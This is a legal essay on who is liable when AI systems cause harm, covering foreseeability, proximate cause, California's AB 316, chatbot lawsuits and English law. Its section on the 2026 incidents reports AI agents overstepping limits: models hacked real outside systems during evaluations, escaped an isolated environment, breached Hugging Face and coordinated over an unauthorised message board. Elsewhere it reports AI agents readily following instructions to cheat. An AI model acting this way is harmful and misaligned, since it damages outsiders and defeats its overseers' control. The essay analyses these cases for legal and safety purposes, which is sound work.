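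A defender of the gap can object that this kind of foresight is too easy to establish. Everybody knows that an AI system might do something unexpected, and if that were enough for blame, every release would be blameworthy, as would every sale of a ladder. The risk therefore has to be specific enough to suggest a precaution. Someone who knows that a model sometimes confirms wrong doses can block dosing questions or keep a pharmacist. Knowing only that the model might do something strange is much less helpful in choosing precautions, though for a system that can act on the outside world it is still a reason to limit what the system can reach and to watch what it does.

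Some errors are still nobody's fault. A model might get a dose wrong because the patient's surname was also the name of a medicine, and perhaps no reasonable test or pharmacist would have caught the error. John Danaher has warned that such cases create a "retribution gap", in which people who want to punish someone may settle on a scapegoat. The law could still make a company compensate the patient.

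A company can also widen the gap by choosing a model it understands poorly over a more predictable one, or by giving an agent wider powers than the task needs. Rosen's Gus had no excuse for what he did after losing control of himself, because he had taken the drug deliberately. A company that chose unpredictability to save money is in a similar position when it pleads that nobody could have predicted the result.

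### Whether the system acts independently

This excuse relies heavily on the word "autonomous", and the legal scholar Daria Kim has criticised how lawyers use it. Her paper "AI-Generated Inventions: Time to Get the Record Straight?" (2020) is about patents and the claim that AI systems invent things by themselves. She argued that a computer still follows people's instructions on how to solve a problem, and that as long as it does, separating the machine's ingenuity from human ingenuity is artificial.

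By the same reasoning, a model's harmful output isn't the work of an independent stranger if people specified the training method, the data and the goal. But people can write instructions without foreseeing the results, so Kim's point doesn't refute the premise about prediction. It does show that "the model did it" and "nobody could have foreseen it" are different claims, and that a company needs evidence for the second.

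Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang would use the system's behaviour as that evidence. They propose a legal fiction called "operational agency", under which a court examines an AI system as if it were an agent without making it a legal person. The court would use how far the system pursued goals as a stand-in for intent, how well it predicted consequences as a stand-in for foresight, and what safeguards its makers had built in as a stand-in for care. It would then place these findings on a causal graph linking the developer, the firms that adapted the model, the deployer and the user, and use the graph to decide how much fault each bears.

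In the pharmacy case, such an inquiry might show that the assistant could calculate a safe dose but that nobody had required it to check its answer against the calculation. That would be useful evidence against whoever designed the service. The foresight test is more doubtful, because a model may encode information about a danger that no one at the company knew about. Courts would also have to avoid letting the fiction make the model itself a defendant, since it has no money to pay damages.

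### How people judge a chain with an AI in it

In experiments published in 2026, researchers asked people to judge chains of events in which a human and an AI system contributed to a harmful outcome. When the human set both the goal and the means, participants thought the human had contributed more to the outcome, even though the human acted earlier in the chain. When the AI chose the means, or both the goal and the means, they thought the AI had contributed more.

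When the researchers swapped the human's and the AI's roles, participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause, even when both performed the same action, so their judgments didn't reflect a simple prejudice against machines. The researchers also divided the AI into a language model and the component that acts on its output, and participants judged that component to be the greater cause.

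Participants also judged the developer to be a major cause of the harm, despite its distance from it. Adding the developer to the story reduced how much causation they attributed to the human user, but not to the AI. People seem to divide causation among the humans as if there were a fixed amount, which is the mistake that makes the regress argument attractive. A caregiver might therefore benefit from drawing attention to the developer, whatever she did wrong. The results don't show who deserves blame, but people's intuitions can matter in court, since some mock jurors also blame the AI.

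Delegating to an AI system can change how people behave as well as how others judge them. Nils Köbis and colleagues, in "Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour" (2025), reported 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people could earn more by reporting higher die rolls than they had seen. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine by giving it explicit rules, choosing the data it would learn from, or setting a dial between accuracy and profit. Fewer than 20% of those who set the dial were honest.

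Those participants could get the machine to lie by asking it for profit, without ever telling it to lie. Köbis and colleagues also gave human and AI agents written instructions to cheat, and the AI agents were much more likely than the humans to follow fully dishonest instructions. Warnings against cheating in the specific task reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The language models in those studies are old, so newer ones may comply less often, but that wouldn't change the result about the people with the dial.

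Together with the experiments on causal chains, this is worrying because people who give an AI system a vague goal find it easier to benefit from wrongdoing, and onlookers then attribute more of the outcome to the AI. A die roll is very different from a medical injury, and most companies don't want their systems to hurt anyone. But a pharmacy chain that told its assistant to "keep approval times low" should answer for what it could expect the assistant to do in response.

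### The 2026 incidents

In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI entered real outside computer systems while being tested for hacking skills. Each developer was using its own model, so it had no customer to blame. It could still blame the model, the test set-up, its staff or an outside partner.

Anthropic first described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open. The company put this down to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and thought the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software around a model, and alignment is the match between a model's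 conduct and what its developers intend.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and changed its assessment. It said it should not have relied on its models' written reasoning to make such strong claims about what they believed.

| | Anthropic in July | Anthropic in September |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pursued the task in its prompt, mostly in the belief that its targets were part of the simulation | Interpreted evidence in a biased way and took harmful actions recklessly |
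| Test set-up | A misconfiguration left internet access open | The same fault, without which Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened |
| Staff | Anthropic and Irregular could have checked internet access and records more carefully | Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise with these mixed signals and no solution within its scope |

Anthropic changed its mind partly because of experiments in which it restarted a model partway through the original record and changed the evidence it saw. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When the researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.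 It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model had stopped by itself once it realised that its target was real, but it continued in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

When the pharmacy chain blames the model, it is blaming the company that made it, whereas Anthropic is blaming its own training. The September account is therefore more critical of the company than the July one, which put more weight on a misunderstanding with a partner. Anthropic also says that it had seen milder forms of both biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models. It had therefore foreseen this kind of behaviour, though its tests before release had not shown how severe it could be.

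Blaming one failure also doesn't rule out blaming the other. Anthropic could have trained the model better and sealed the test environment better, and either might have prevented the harm. In July the company wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture". Engineers use blameless reviews so that colleagues will speak frankly about what went wrong. Like the NTSB's findings on the Uber crash, these reviews are meant to prevent further accidents and don't settle who was at fault. Irregular said little in public about its own part. A spokesperson told Axios that the firm's investigation was continuing and that it appreciated Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency" (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

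OpenAI's models had escaped an isolated environment on their own and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the intrusion peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. It later admitted that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

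OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, but that is a poor excuse for the company running the test. OpenAI says in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Anthropic makes a similar point about the safeguards on its released models, which it had left off to measure what the models could do. Leaving safeguards off can be a reasonable way to run a test, but only if the environment is secure, and people decide whether it is secure enough.

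The outside investigators looked mainly at the agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe agents that coordinated over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. Two of the three investigators worked for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and the third for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. Because their inquiry was about how the agents behaved, its emphasis on the agents is not a finding that the managers did nothing wrong.

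Misconfiguration can't explain every case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The model may still have been at fault, but so may the people who gave it that access without the model's usual safeguards.

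### Who "accesses" a computer under US hacking law

After the incidents, some people asked why prosecutors hadn't charged the companies under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a general view that charges were unlikely, partly because the act requires intentional access and no human had decided to break in. It also cites TechCrunch's suggestion that prosecutors might be keener to act against a Chinese developer. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but its chief executive said publicly that he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

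The responsibility gap may be real for crimes defined by intention, because someone must have intended the act and carelessness isn't enough. But if Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused a loss that the law compensates. It wouldn't have to show that anyone intended the intrusion.

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, a federal appeals court considered who does the "accessing" when an AI agent shops online for a user. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon's site at a user's request. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to do so. The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith (2026).

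The act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, so the court had to identify a person. It found that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. It ruled out the Assistant, which it called "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the evidence before it, the court also ruled out Perplexity, because Perplexity's servers received pictures of the user's screen from the Assistant and sent it instructions, but never communicated directly with Amazon's servers.

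Amazon had a reasonable argument that the company whose servers direct an agent is the one acting through it. In a 2016 case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the same court had held a company liable for causing messages to appear on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Smith replied that the court had assumed access in that case without discussing it. He also relied on the rule that judges should read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. He added that, on Amazon's reading, ordinary shoppers might be prosecuted for helping Perplexity gain access.

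The court ruled only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking act and a similar California law. A company that cited the ruling as proof that users are responsible for whatever an agent does would be overstating it. The court left open whether a developer with more control over an agent could be the one gaining access. Smith expressly did not decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other settings, including claims for personal injury and other civil wrongs. Nor did he find that the shoppers had done anything wrong. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

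Even if courts extended the same reasoning to the test incidents, it wouldn't help the developers much, because the users were the developers themselves or the partners and institutes that ran the tests.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A Canadian tribunal had already rejected Air Canada's simpler attempt to treat its chatbot as a separate wrongdoer. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about fares to his grandmother's funeral. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay because its policy, on another page of its website, required him to apply before he flew. In 2024 the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees.

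According to the tribunal that heard the case over Air Canada's chatbot, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted "in effect" to treating the chatbot as a separate entity and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether a chatbot or an ordinary page provided it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes this passage of the decision. News reports often say that Air Canada itself called the chatbot a separate legal entity, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, repeats one of them, but in the quoted passage that description is the tribunal's.

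The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The same reasoning would apply to the pharmacy chain if it denied responsibility for its assistant. But the case was small and the decision doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada was also the only company behind the chatbot involved in the dispute, so the tribunal didn't have to decide what happens when a deployer blames the developer of the underlying model.

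### California's AB 316

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, bars the defence that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". It applies in civil cases to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff.

The law covers the whole chain, from the developer to the caregiver. A defendant may still present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The pharmacy chain can therefore still blame the developer or the caregiver, but it can't leave the blame with the model.

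Supporters wanted to settle the point before companies spent years litigating it. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter from one of the bill's sponsors to the governor, argues that an AI system has no bank account or insurance, so a victim who could blame only the system would receive nothing. Companies would also have less reason to be careful. The institute compares the law to a dog-bite case, in which a negligent owner can't shift blame to the dog. The comparison is apt because a dog acts by itself and we still ask what the owner should have done. But California generally makes dog owners pay for bites even when they were not negligent. AB 316 doesn't impose that kind of liability for AI, so plaintiffs must still prove every part of their case.

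Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed the bill because it told defendants what they could not argue before legislators had decided when plaintiffs could sue. TechNet, another industry group, feared that the ban would amount to strict liability. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also warned that courts might exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even if it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or other parties' fault. The final text protects evidence on those three subjects, and the Children's Advocacy Institute says that Senate amendments removed the opposition.

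The law may not have been necessary. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had used the defence successfully, and the Assembly committee doubted that it would succeed in California. But the Assembly committee did expect harder cases, in which an AI system did something that nobody wanted and that nobody could trace to a human design choice. It quoted another committee's view that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably.

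The committees were analysing an earlier version of the bill. The final law, AB 316, rejects the idea that an AI system can take the place of a human defendant, but it expressly preserves evidence about foreseeability. A defendant can therefore still argue that no careful company could have predicted what its system did. It seems right to let companies argue this case by case, since a company that does so has to answer questions about what it tested and what it knew.

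The pharmacy developer would do badly on those questions, because its own tests had shown the fault. The pharmacy chain might do better if nobody had told it about the fault, though it would have to explain why it expected the assistant to make no dosing errors. The developer would probably stop blaming the model and argue causation instead, claiming that the chain's decision to remove its pharmacists, or the caregiver's wrong weight and skipped warning, had broken the link between the model's release and the patient's injury.

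## Proximate cause and the acts of later parties

In a US negligence case, the defendant's breach, meaning its failure to take the care it owed, must be both a factual cause and a proximate cause of the harm. The proximate cause requirement limits liability, so a careless party isn't liable for every harm its carelessness causes. To apply it, courts consider whether the harm came from the risks that made the conduct wrongful, and whether a later act was a superseding cause, which relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability.

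In the pharmacy case, the developer can point to the later mistakes of the pharmacy chain and the caregiver, and the chain can point to the caregiver's. The best-known statements of the rules are in two editions of the *Restatement of Torts*, the *Second* (1965) and the *Third* (whose first volume on physical harm came out in 2010). Neither binds a court, but many courts follow one or the other.

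### Factual cause

All three parties would find it hard to deny factual cause, because correcting any one of their failures would probably have kept the patient safe. A court would still examine whether each failure contributed to the injury. If the dose was safe for the weight the caregiver typed, the model made no mistake, and the fault the developer knew about did not contribute. If a pharmacist who saw the same wrong weight would have approved the same dose, dropping the review made no difference either. So suppose that a repaired model would have rejected the dose, and that a pharmacist would have noticed the weight looked wrong.

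In California, a jury considers whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (Ayanian) cites *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991) for this test. In that case the California Supreme Court also told trial judges to stop using a jury instruction about "proximate cause", partly because jurors might think it meant the cause nearest in time or place. That misunderstanding would help developers and deployers, since the user is nearly always nearest to the harm. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (Kowert, 2017) reports that after a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, Tesla said the driver's negligence was a more immediate cause than anything the programmer had done. Even if that was true, Tesla could also have been a cause.

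### Whether the harm came from the risk

Under § 29 of the Third Restatement, a party is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a nine-year-old girl, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was careless because the gun might go off, not because it was heavy, so he isn't liable for the broken toe.

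The pharmacy developer was careless because its silence about dosing errors put patients at risk of unsafe doses, and the patient received one. If the caregiver had instead tripped over a charging cable while using the assistant, that silence would be irrelevant.

Courts differ over how closely the harm must match the risk. Suppose the repair would have cost $5 million and prevented expected losses of $3 million from overdoses, $2 million from underdoses and $2 million from dangerous combinations of medicines. The losses total $7 million, which is more than the repair would have cost, so skipping it was negligent under Judge Hand's formula. Under the approach Kowert calls "refocused breach", the patient must show that the risk of overdose alone would have justified the repair, and loses because $3 million is less than $5 million. Under the "array of risks" approach, overdose only has to be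 one of the risks that together made the conduct negligent, so the patient wins.

Kowert finds that courts increasingly prefer the array approach. Without it, the developer of a general-purpose model could divide the model's risks into thousands of small ones and escape liability for all of them.

### When a later act supersedes

The Second Restatement has separate rules for different kinds of later events:

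| Section | Later event | Effect on the earlier wrongdoer's liability |
|---|---|---|
| 442 | Any | Courts weigh several factors, including whether the event led to a different kind of harm, how extraordinary it was, whether the earlier negligence set it off, and how culpable the later party was |
| 442A and 442B | An event whose risk the earlier party created or increased | Liability continues, unless somebody intentionally caused a harm outside that risk |
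| 443–446 | A normal response to the situation, such as panic, self-protection or rescue | Liability continues |
| 447 | A negligent act | Liability continues if the earlier party should have expected such an act, if the act wasn't highly extraordinary, or if it was a normal response that wasn't extraordinarily careless |
| 448 | An intentional wrong or crime | Liability ends, unless the earlier party should have realised that somebody might take the opportunity |
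| 449 | Any act whose likelihood was one of the hazards that made the earlier party negligent | Liability continues |

Section 449 is the most important of these for a supply chain. If a party was careless because it failed to guard against someone else's mistake or crime, that mistake or crime can't relieve it of liability. Otherwise, the duty to guard against other people's acts would lapse whenever those acts caused harm. Kowert quotes two examples from Judge Richard Posner: a hospital that fails to watch a patient it knows to be suicidal can't treat the suicide as a superseding cause, and a zoo that lets a tiger escape can't treat what the tiger does as one.

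The Third Restatement replaces most of these rules with § 34. When an independent act or a force of nature is also a factual cause, the earlier party is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful, the same limit as in § 29. A later act does not by itself end liability, though a very unusual one may be evidence that the harm came from some other risk.

The cases Kowert collects show the change. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), gasoline from a derailed tank car ran into a street, and a man struck a match. The court thought the railroad could be liable if he had been lighting a cigar, but not if he had started the fire on purpose. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had skipped his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a poorly protected construction site, badly injuring a worker. New York's highest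 court held that a jury could hold the contractor liable, because the contractor didn't have to foresee exactly how a car would enter the site.

Kowert concludes that superseding cause is disappearing as a separate doctrine and won't completely protect AI developers. He is probably right about careless users but less convincing about crimes, since he acknowledges that some courts still give criminal acts considerable weight.

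The best precedent in his collection for an upstream party may be *Braun v. New Hope Township*. A farmer broke a "road closed" sign with his tractor. The township found out and put the sign back, but lower than before and at the side of the road instead of the middle. When somebody had an accident there a month later, the court held that the township's bad repair relieved the farmer of liability. The township had learned of the danger and taken charge of it. Section 452 of the Second Restatement makes a similar exception when the whole duty to prevent the harm has passed to somebody else.

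### Free and deliberate acts

The traditional rule about crimes reflects a common idea about causes. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), Hart and Honoré argued that we normally stop tracing a harm back when we reach a free, deliberate and informed act by someone who meant to bring it about. They imagined a man who throws a lit cigarette into dry bracken. He has caused the forest fire if a breeze spreads the flames, but if they are about to go out when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger has caused it.

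English criminal law still uses this idea. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords held that a man who supplied heroin was not guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed adult freely injected it and died.

Hart and Honoré thought that a later act does not have this effect if the person acts under pressure, by mistake or without knowing important facts, because the act is then not free and fully informed. They also recognised that a party can be liable for giving someone else the opportunity to do harm. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator went out and left a client's house unlocked, and a thief took her jewellery. The theft was free and deliberate, but the decorator was liable because he should have locked the door to keep thieves out.

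On this account, the pharmacy chain's decision cuts off the developer's liability only if the chain acted freely and knew about the danger, in which case the chain has no excuse. If the chain was ignorant of the danger or under real pressure, its decision doesn't protect the developer. The regress argument works only if both are excused, but the stronger the chain's excuse is, the weaker the developer's becomes.

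German criminal lawyers once defended a stricter cut-off, the *Regressverbot* (literally, "ban on going back"). In the version Reinhard Frank made well known in the early twentieth century, nothing that came before a free and deliberate act aimed at a result could count as a cause of that result. Under this rule, a shopkeeper who carelessly sold a gun to a man shouting threats would not have caused the killing that followed.

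The ban fitted badly with the German courts' theory of causation, which counted every necessary condition of a result as a cause. If the man could not have shot anyone without the gun, the sale was a cause on that theory, however freely he chose to shoot. The ban would also have let careless contributors go free, because German law punishes people for helping with a crime only if they help intentionally. The Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest criminal court, refused to accept this. In a 1920s case about deaths from a fire in unsafe attic flats, it allowed a conviction for negligent killing even if somebody else had started the fire on purpose.

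Later German scholars, notably Claus Roxin, stopped treating the problem as a question of causation. They ask whether the defendant created a legally disapproved risk and whether that risk produced the result, a test close to § 29. Günther Jakobs kept the old name for a narrower idea, that a person who does something ordinary and harmless isn't responsible when others use it to cause harm. A baker who sells a roll is not responsible if the customer poisons it and serves it to a guest. The developer of a sound general-purpose model could fairly compare itself to the baker when a criminal misuses the model. The pharmacy developer can't, because it supplied a product it knew was faulty.

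### The chatbot lawsuits

Several American lawsuits allege that a chatbot contributed to a death. They are a harder test of these rules than the pharmacy case, because the user's last act was deliberate rather than a typing error. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, with exceptions such as the one for Posner's hospital. The rulings so far in the suits discussed here concern pleadings or procedure, and none decides whether a chatbot caused a death.

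In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleges that conversations on Character AI, an app that offers chatbots modelled on fictional characters, were instrumental in her 14-year-old son's suicide. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused in part to dismiss the suit. She found that the mother had adequately pleaded, among other things, that the defendants owed a duty of care and that Google could be liable as the maker of a component (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). The case could therefore continue against a company upstream of the app. But a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss takes the allegations as true, so the decision does not establish the facts or the cause of death. The parties in a similar Colorado case, *Montoya*, told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed in principle to settle, and a settlement usually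 leaves causation undecided.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had guided their 16-year-old son towards suicide. OpenAI denied in its answer that ChatGPT caused his death, as Carrier Management reported. It made several points that belong to different parts of the test:

- **He had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT.** This is an argument about factual cause. It would succeed if he would have died when he did without ChatGPT, but a person's earlier troubles don't prevent something else from being a substantial factor in his death.
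- **ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help.** This mostly concerns whether OpenAI took reasonable care. A jury would have to weigh it against whatever else the chatbot told him.
- **People he turned to ignored him.** OpenAI attributes this account to Adam himself. Even if it is accurate, another person's failure to prevent a harm seldom relieves the party that helped to create the danger.
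- **He broke the terms of use.** The family's lawyer described this argument and objected that Adam had used ChatGPT in "the very way it was programmed to act".

The terms of use could easily hurt OpenAI's case on proximate cause. A company that forbids a dangerous use has usually thought of it, so the prohibition is evidence that the use was foreseeable. Under § 449, if OpenAI was careless in failing to protect vulnerable users from harming themselves, their self-harm can't be a superseding cause, though the plaintiffs still have to prove the carelessness. A 16-year-old in crisis is also very different from the fully informed adult in *Kennedy*.

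OpenAI filed that answer early in the case. Courts have since combined many private suits against OpenAI in California into one coordinated proceeding, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 18 October 2026). The article also describes new suits by eight state attorneys general, who mainly allege that OpenAI falsely claimed its products were safe.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI in a California court in December 2025, and his estate sued in federal court later that month. Both estates allege that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions, and his estate claims that it convinced him his mother was trying to kill him. If that is true, Hart and Honoré's cut-off would be hard to apply, because his act was deliberate but not informed: he acted on a false belief that ChatGPT had strengthened.

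In 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the son's case while the mother's went ahead, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The ruling was procedural, but one of his reasons bears on § 29. A design that causes a user's suicide doesn't necessarily cause the user to kill someone else, and a company may know of one danger and not the other. The mother's estate may therefore have to show that violence against others, not only self-harm, was among the risks that made OpenAI's conduct careless.

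The suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University depends even more on a later crime. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Law360's next report on a filing in the case, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, describes an argument that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct.

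A company can know that some users will plan violence without knowing of one man's plans. Section 449 requires only this general knowledge, but it applies only to a negligent party, and OpenAI says it had no duty to warn. The Florida Supreme Court held in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992) that a duty of care arises when conduct creates a general and foreseeable risk to others, and it treated the particular injury as a matter of proximate cause. That holding would help the plaintiff if Florida law governs the claim. However, courts are usually reluctant to make anyone responsible for controlling another adult, and a duty to warn could require a company to monitor its users' private conversations.

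### The English position

On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on unintended harms caused by AI. The statement concludes that English law can generally deal with such harms without a special AI regime. It isn't binding, although a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs the taskforce.

Under English law, a developer is unlikely to be liable when a criminal misuses its system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer failed to prevent misuse that it could and should have prevented. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances must be for the developer to be liable. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's comparison with a knife manufacturer, which knows that some people will stab others but isn't generally liable when they do. In *AI liability*,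 A&O Shearman doubts that the comparison is strong enough, because the misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage. A knife maker also can't see its knives in use or update them after the sale, whereas many AI companies can do both with their models. On the developer's side of the argument, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives "jailbreaking", in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, as an example of a later act that might break the chain of causation.

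The taskforce thinks, by contrast, that the developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted in Pinsent Masons, *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*). But it thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. A&O Shearman observes that this may leave the firms that build applications in a "squeezed middle", liable to the people they harm but unable to recover from their suppliers.

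The pharmacy developer wouldn't benefit much from this. It had tested its model on medicine doses, so it could hardly call that use unforeseeable, and the caregiver was careless rather than criminal. The caregiver's mistakes wouldn't ordinarily reduce the patient's damages either, because contributory negligence depends on the fault of the person who was harmed.

The final statement also discusses *material contribution to damage*, an exception to the but-for test. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the taskforce's example of two plants, one run by people and the other by AI, that negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. But if neither could have done so alone, each plant already passes the but-for test, because the river would have stayed below the threshold without that plant's waste.

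A third plant shows why the exception is useful. Suppose the threshold is 100 units and each of three plants discharges 50. Any two would cause the damage, so no single plant is necessary or sufficient. This fits the rule as described in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). A court can still hold each plant liable if it materially contributed to the damage. The same would be true if a pharmacy's assistant needed two of its three models to approve a dose, and all three wrongly approved it.

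Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) distinguishes this rule from the one in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and no one could prove scientifically whose asbestos had caused their cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough to prove that each employer had materially increased the risk. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why either approach couldn't extend to AI, but English courts have so far used *Fairchild* only for personal injury.

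The patient in the pharmacy case needs neither exception if all three failures pass the but-for test. The exceptions might matter if nobody had kept a record of which model answered the caregiver. According to A&O Shearman, English judges could also draw inferences in the patient's favour if the defendant should have kept such records but didn't.

### The three parties in the pharmacy case

| Party | Risk that made its conduct wrongful | Later acts it could cite | Likely result |
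|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model confirms an unsafe dose and nobody catches it | The removal of pharmacist review, the wrong weight and the skipped warning | A proximate cause if it kept quiet, but with a possible defence if it gave a full warning |
| Pharmacy chain | An error by the assistant or a customer gets past the only remaining checks | The wrong weight and the skipped warning | A proximate cause |
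| Caregiver | A wrong weight leads to a wrong dose | The assistant's approval | A proximate cause if she was careless |

The pharmacy chain has the weakest argument that a later act relieves it of liability. Pharmacists review prescriptions partly because customers make mistakes. If dropping the review was careless for that reason, § 449 prevents the chain from arguing that the caregiver's mistake was a superseding cause.

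The developer's liability depends on what it disclosed. If it told nobody about the fault, it should have expected some customers to use the model for medicines without extra checks, since they had no reason to think such checks were necessary. The chain's decision to remove its pharmacists would then be part of the risk that made the developer's silence careless.

If the developer gave a clear warning, the chain's decision looks more like the township's repair in *Braun*. But businesses often cut costs, so a jury might not find it extraordinary that a pharmacy ignored a warning to save time. The developer would have a much better defence if the chain had also promised in writing to keep its pharmacists and then secretly removed them.

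The caregiver acted last, so the other parties' earlier decisions can't supersede her mistake. The assistant's approval came later, but it was the kind of result a wrong weight might produce. Her better argument is that she wasn't careless, because typing errors are common and the warning may have been easy to miss. If a jury agreed, she would owe nothing, but that wouldn't help the developer or the chain.

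Several parties can be proximate causes of the same injury, so a court doesn't have to choose between the developer and later parties in the chain. Each is a proximate cause if it was careless about a risk that then led to the patient's injury. How much each should pay is a separate question.

### How "unforeseeable" can restart the regress

These rules depend on how a court describes the harm. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects claimants to describe AI risks in general terms and defendants to focus on the particular chain of events. It was easy to foresee that a patient might receive an unsafe dose, but hardly anyone could have foreseen that this caregiver would type this weight, skip this warning and receive this answer from an assistant that no pharmacist was supervising. If courts accept such narrow descriptions, every party can say its part in the accident was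 unforeseeable, and the patient is left with no one to hold responsible, as in the regress argument.

Narrow descriptions also make a predictable accident sound like a freak event. Suppose one question in 100 contains a wrong weight, the customer skips the warning in one in ten of those cases, and the model wrongly confirms one in 1,000 of the resulting doses. The whole sequence would then happen once in a million questions on average, or five times a year on a service that answers five million questions a year.

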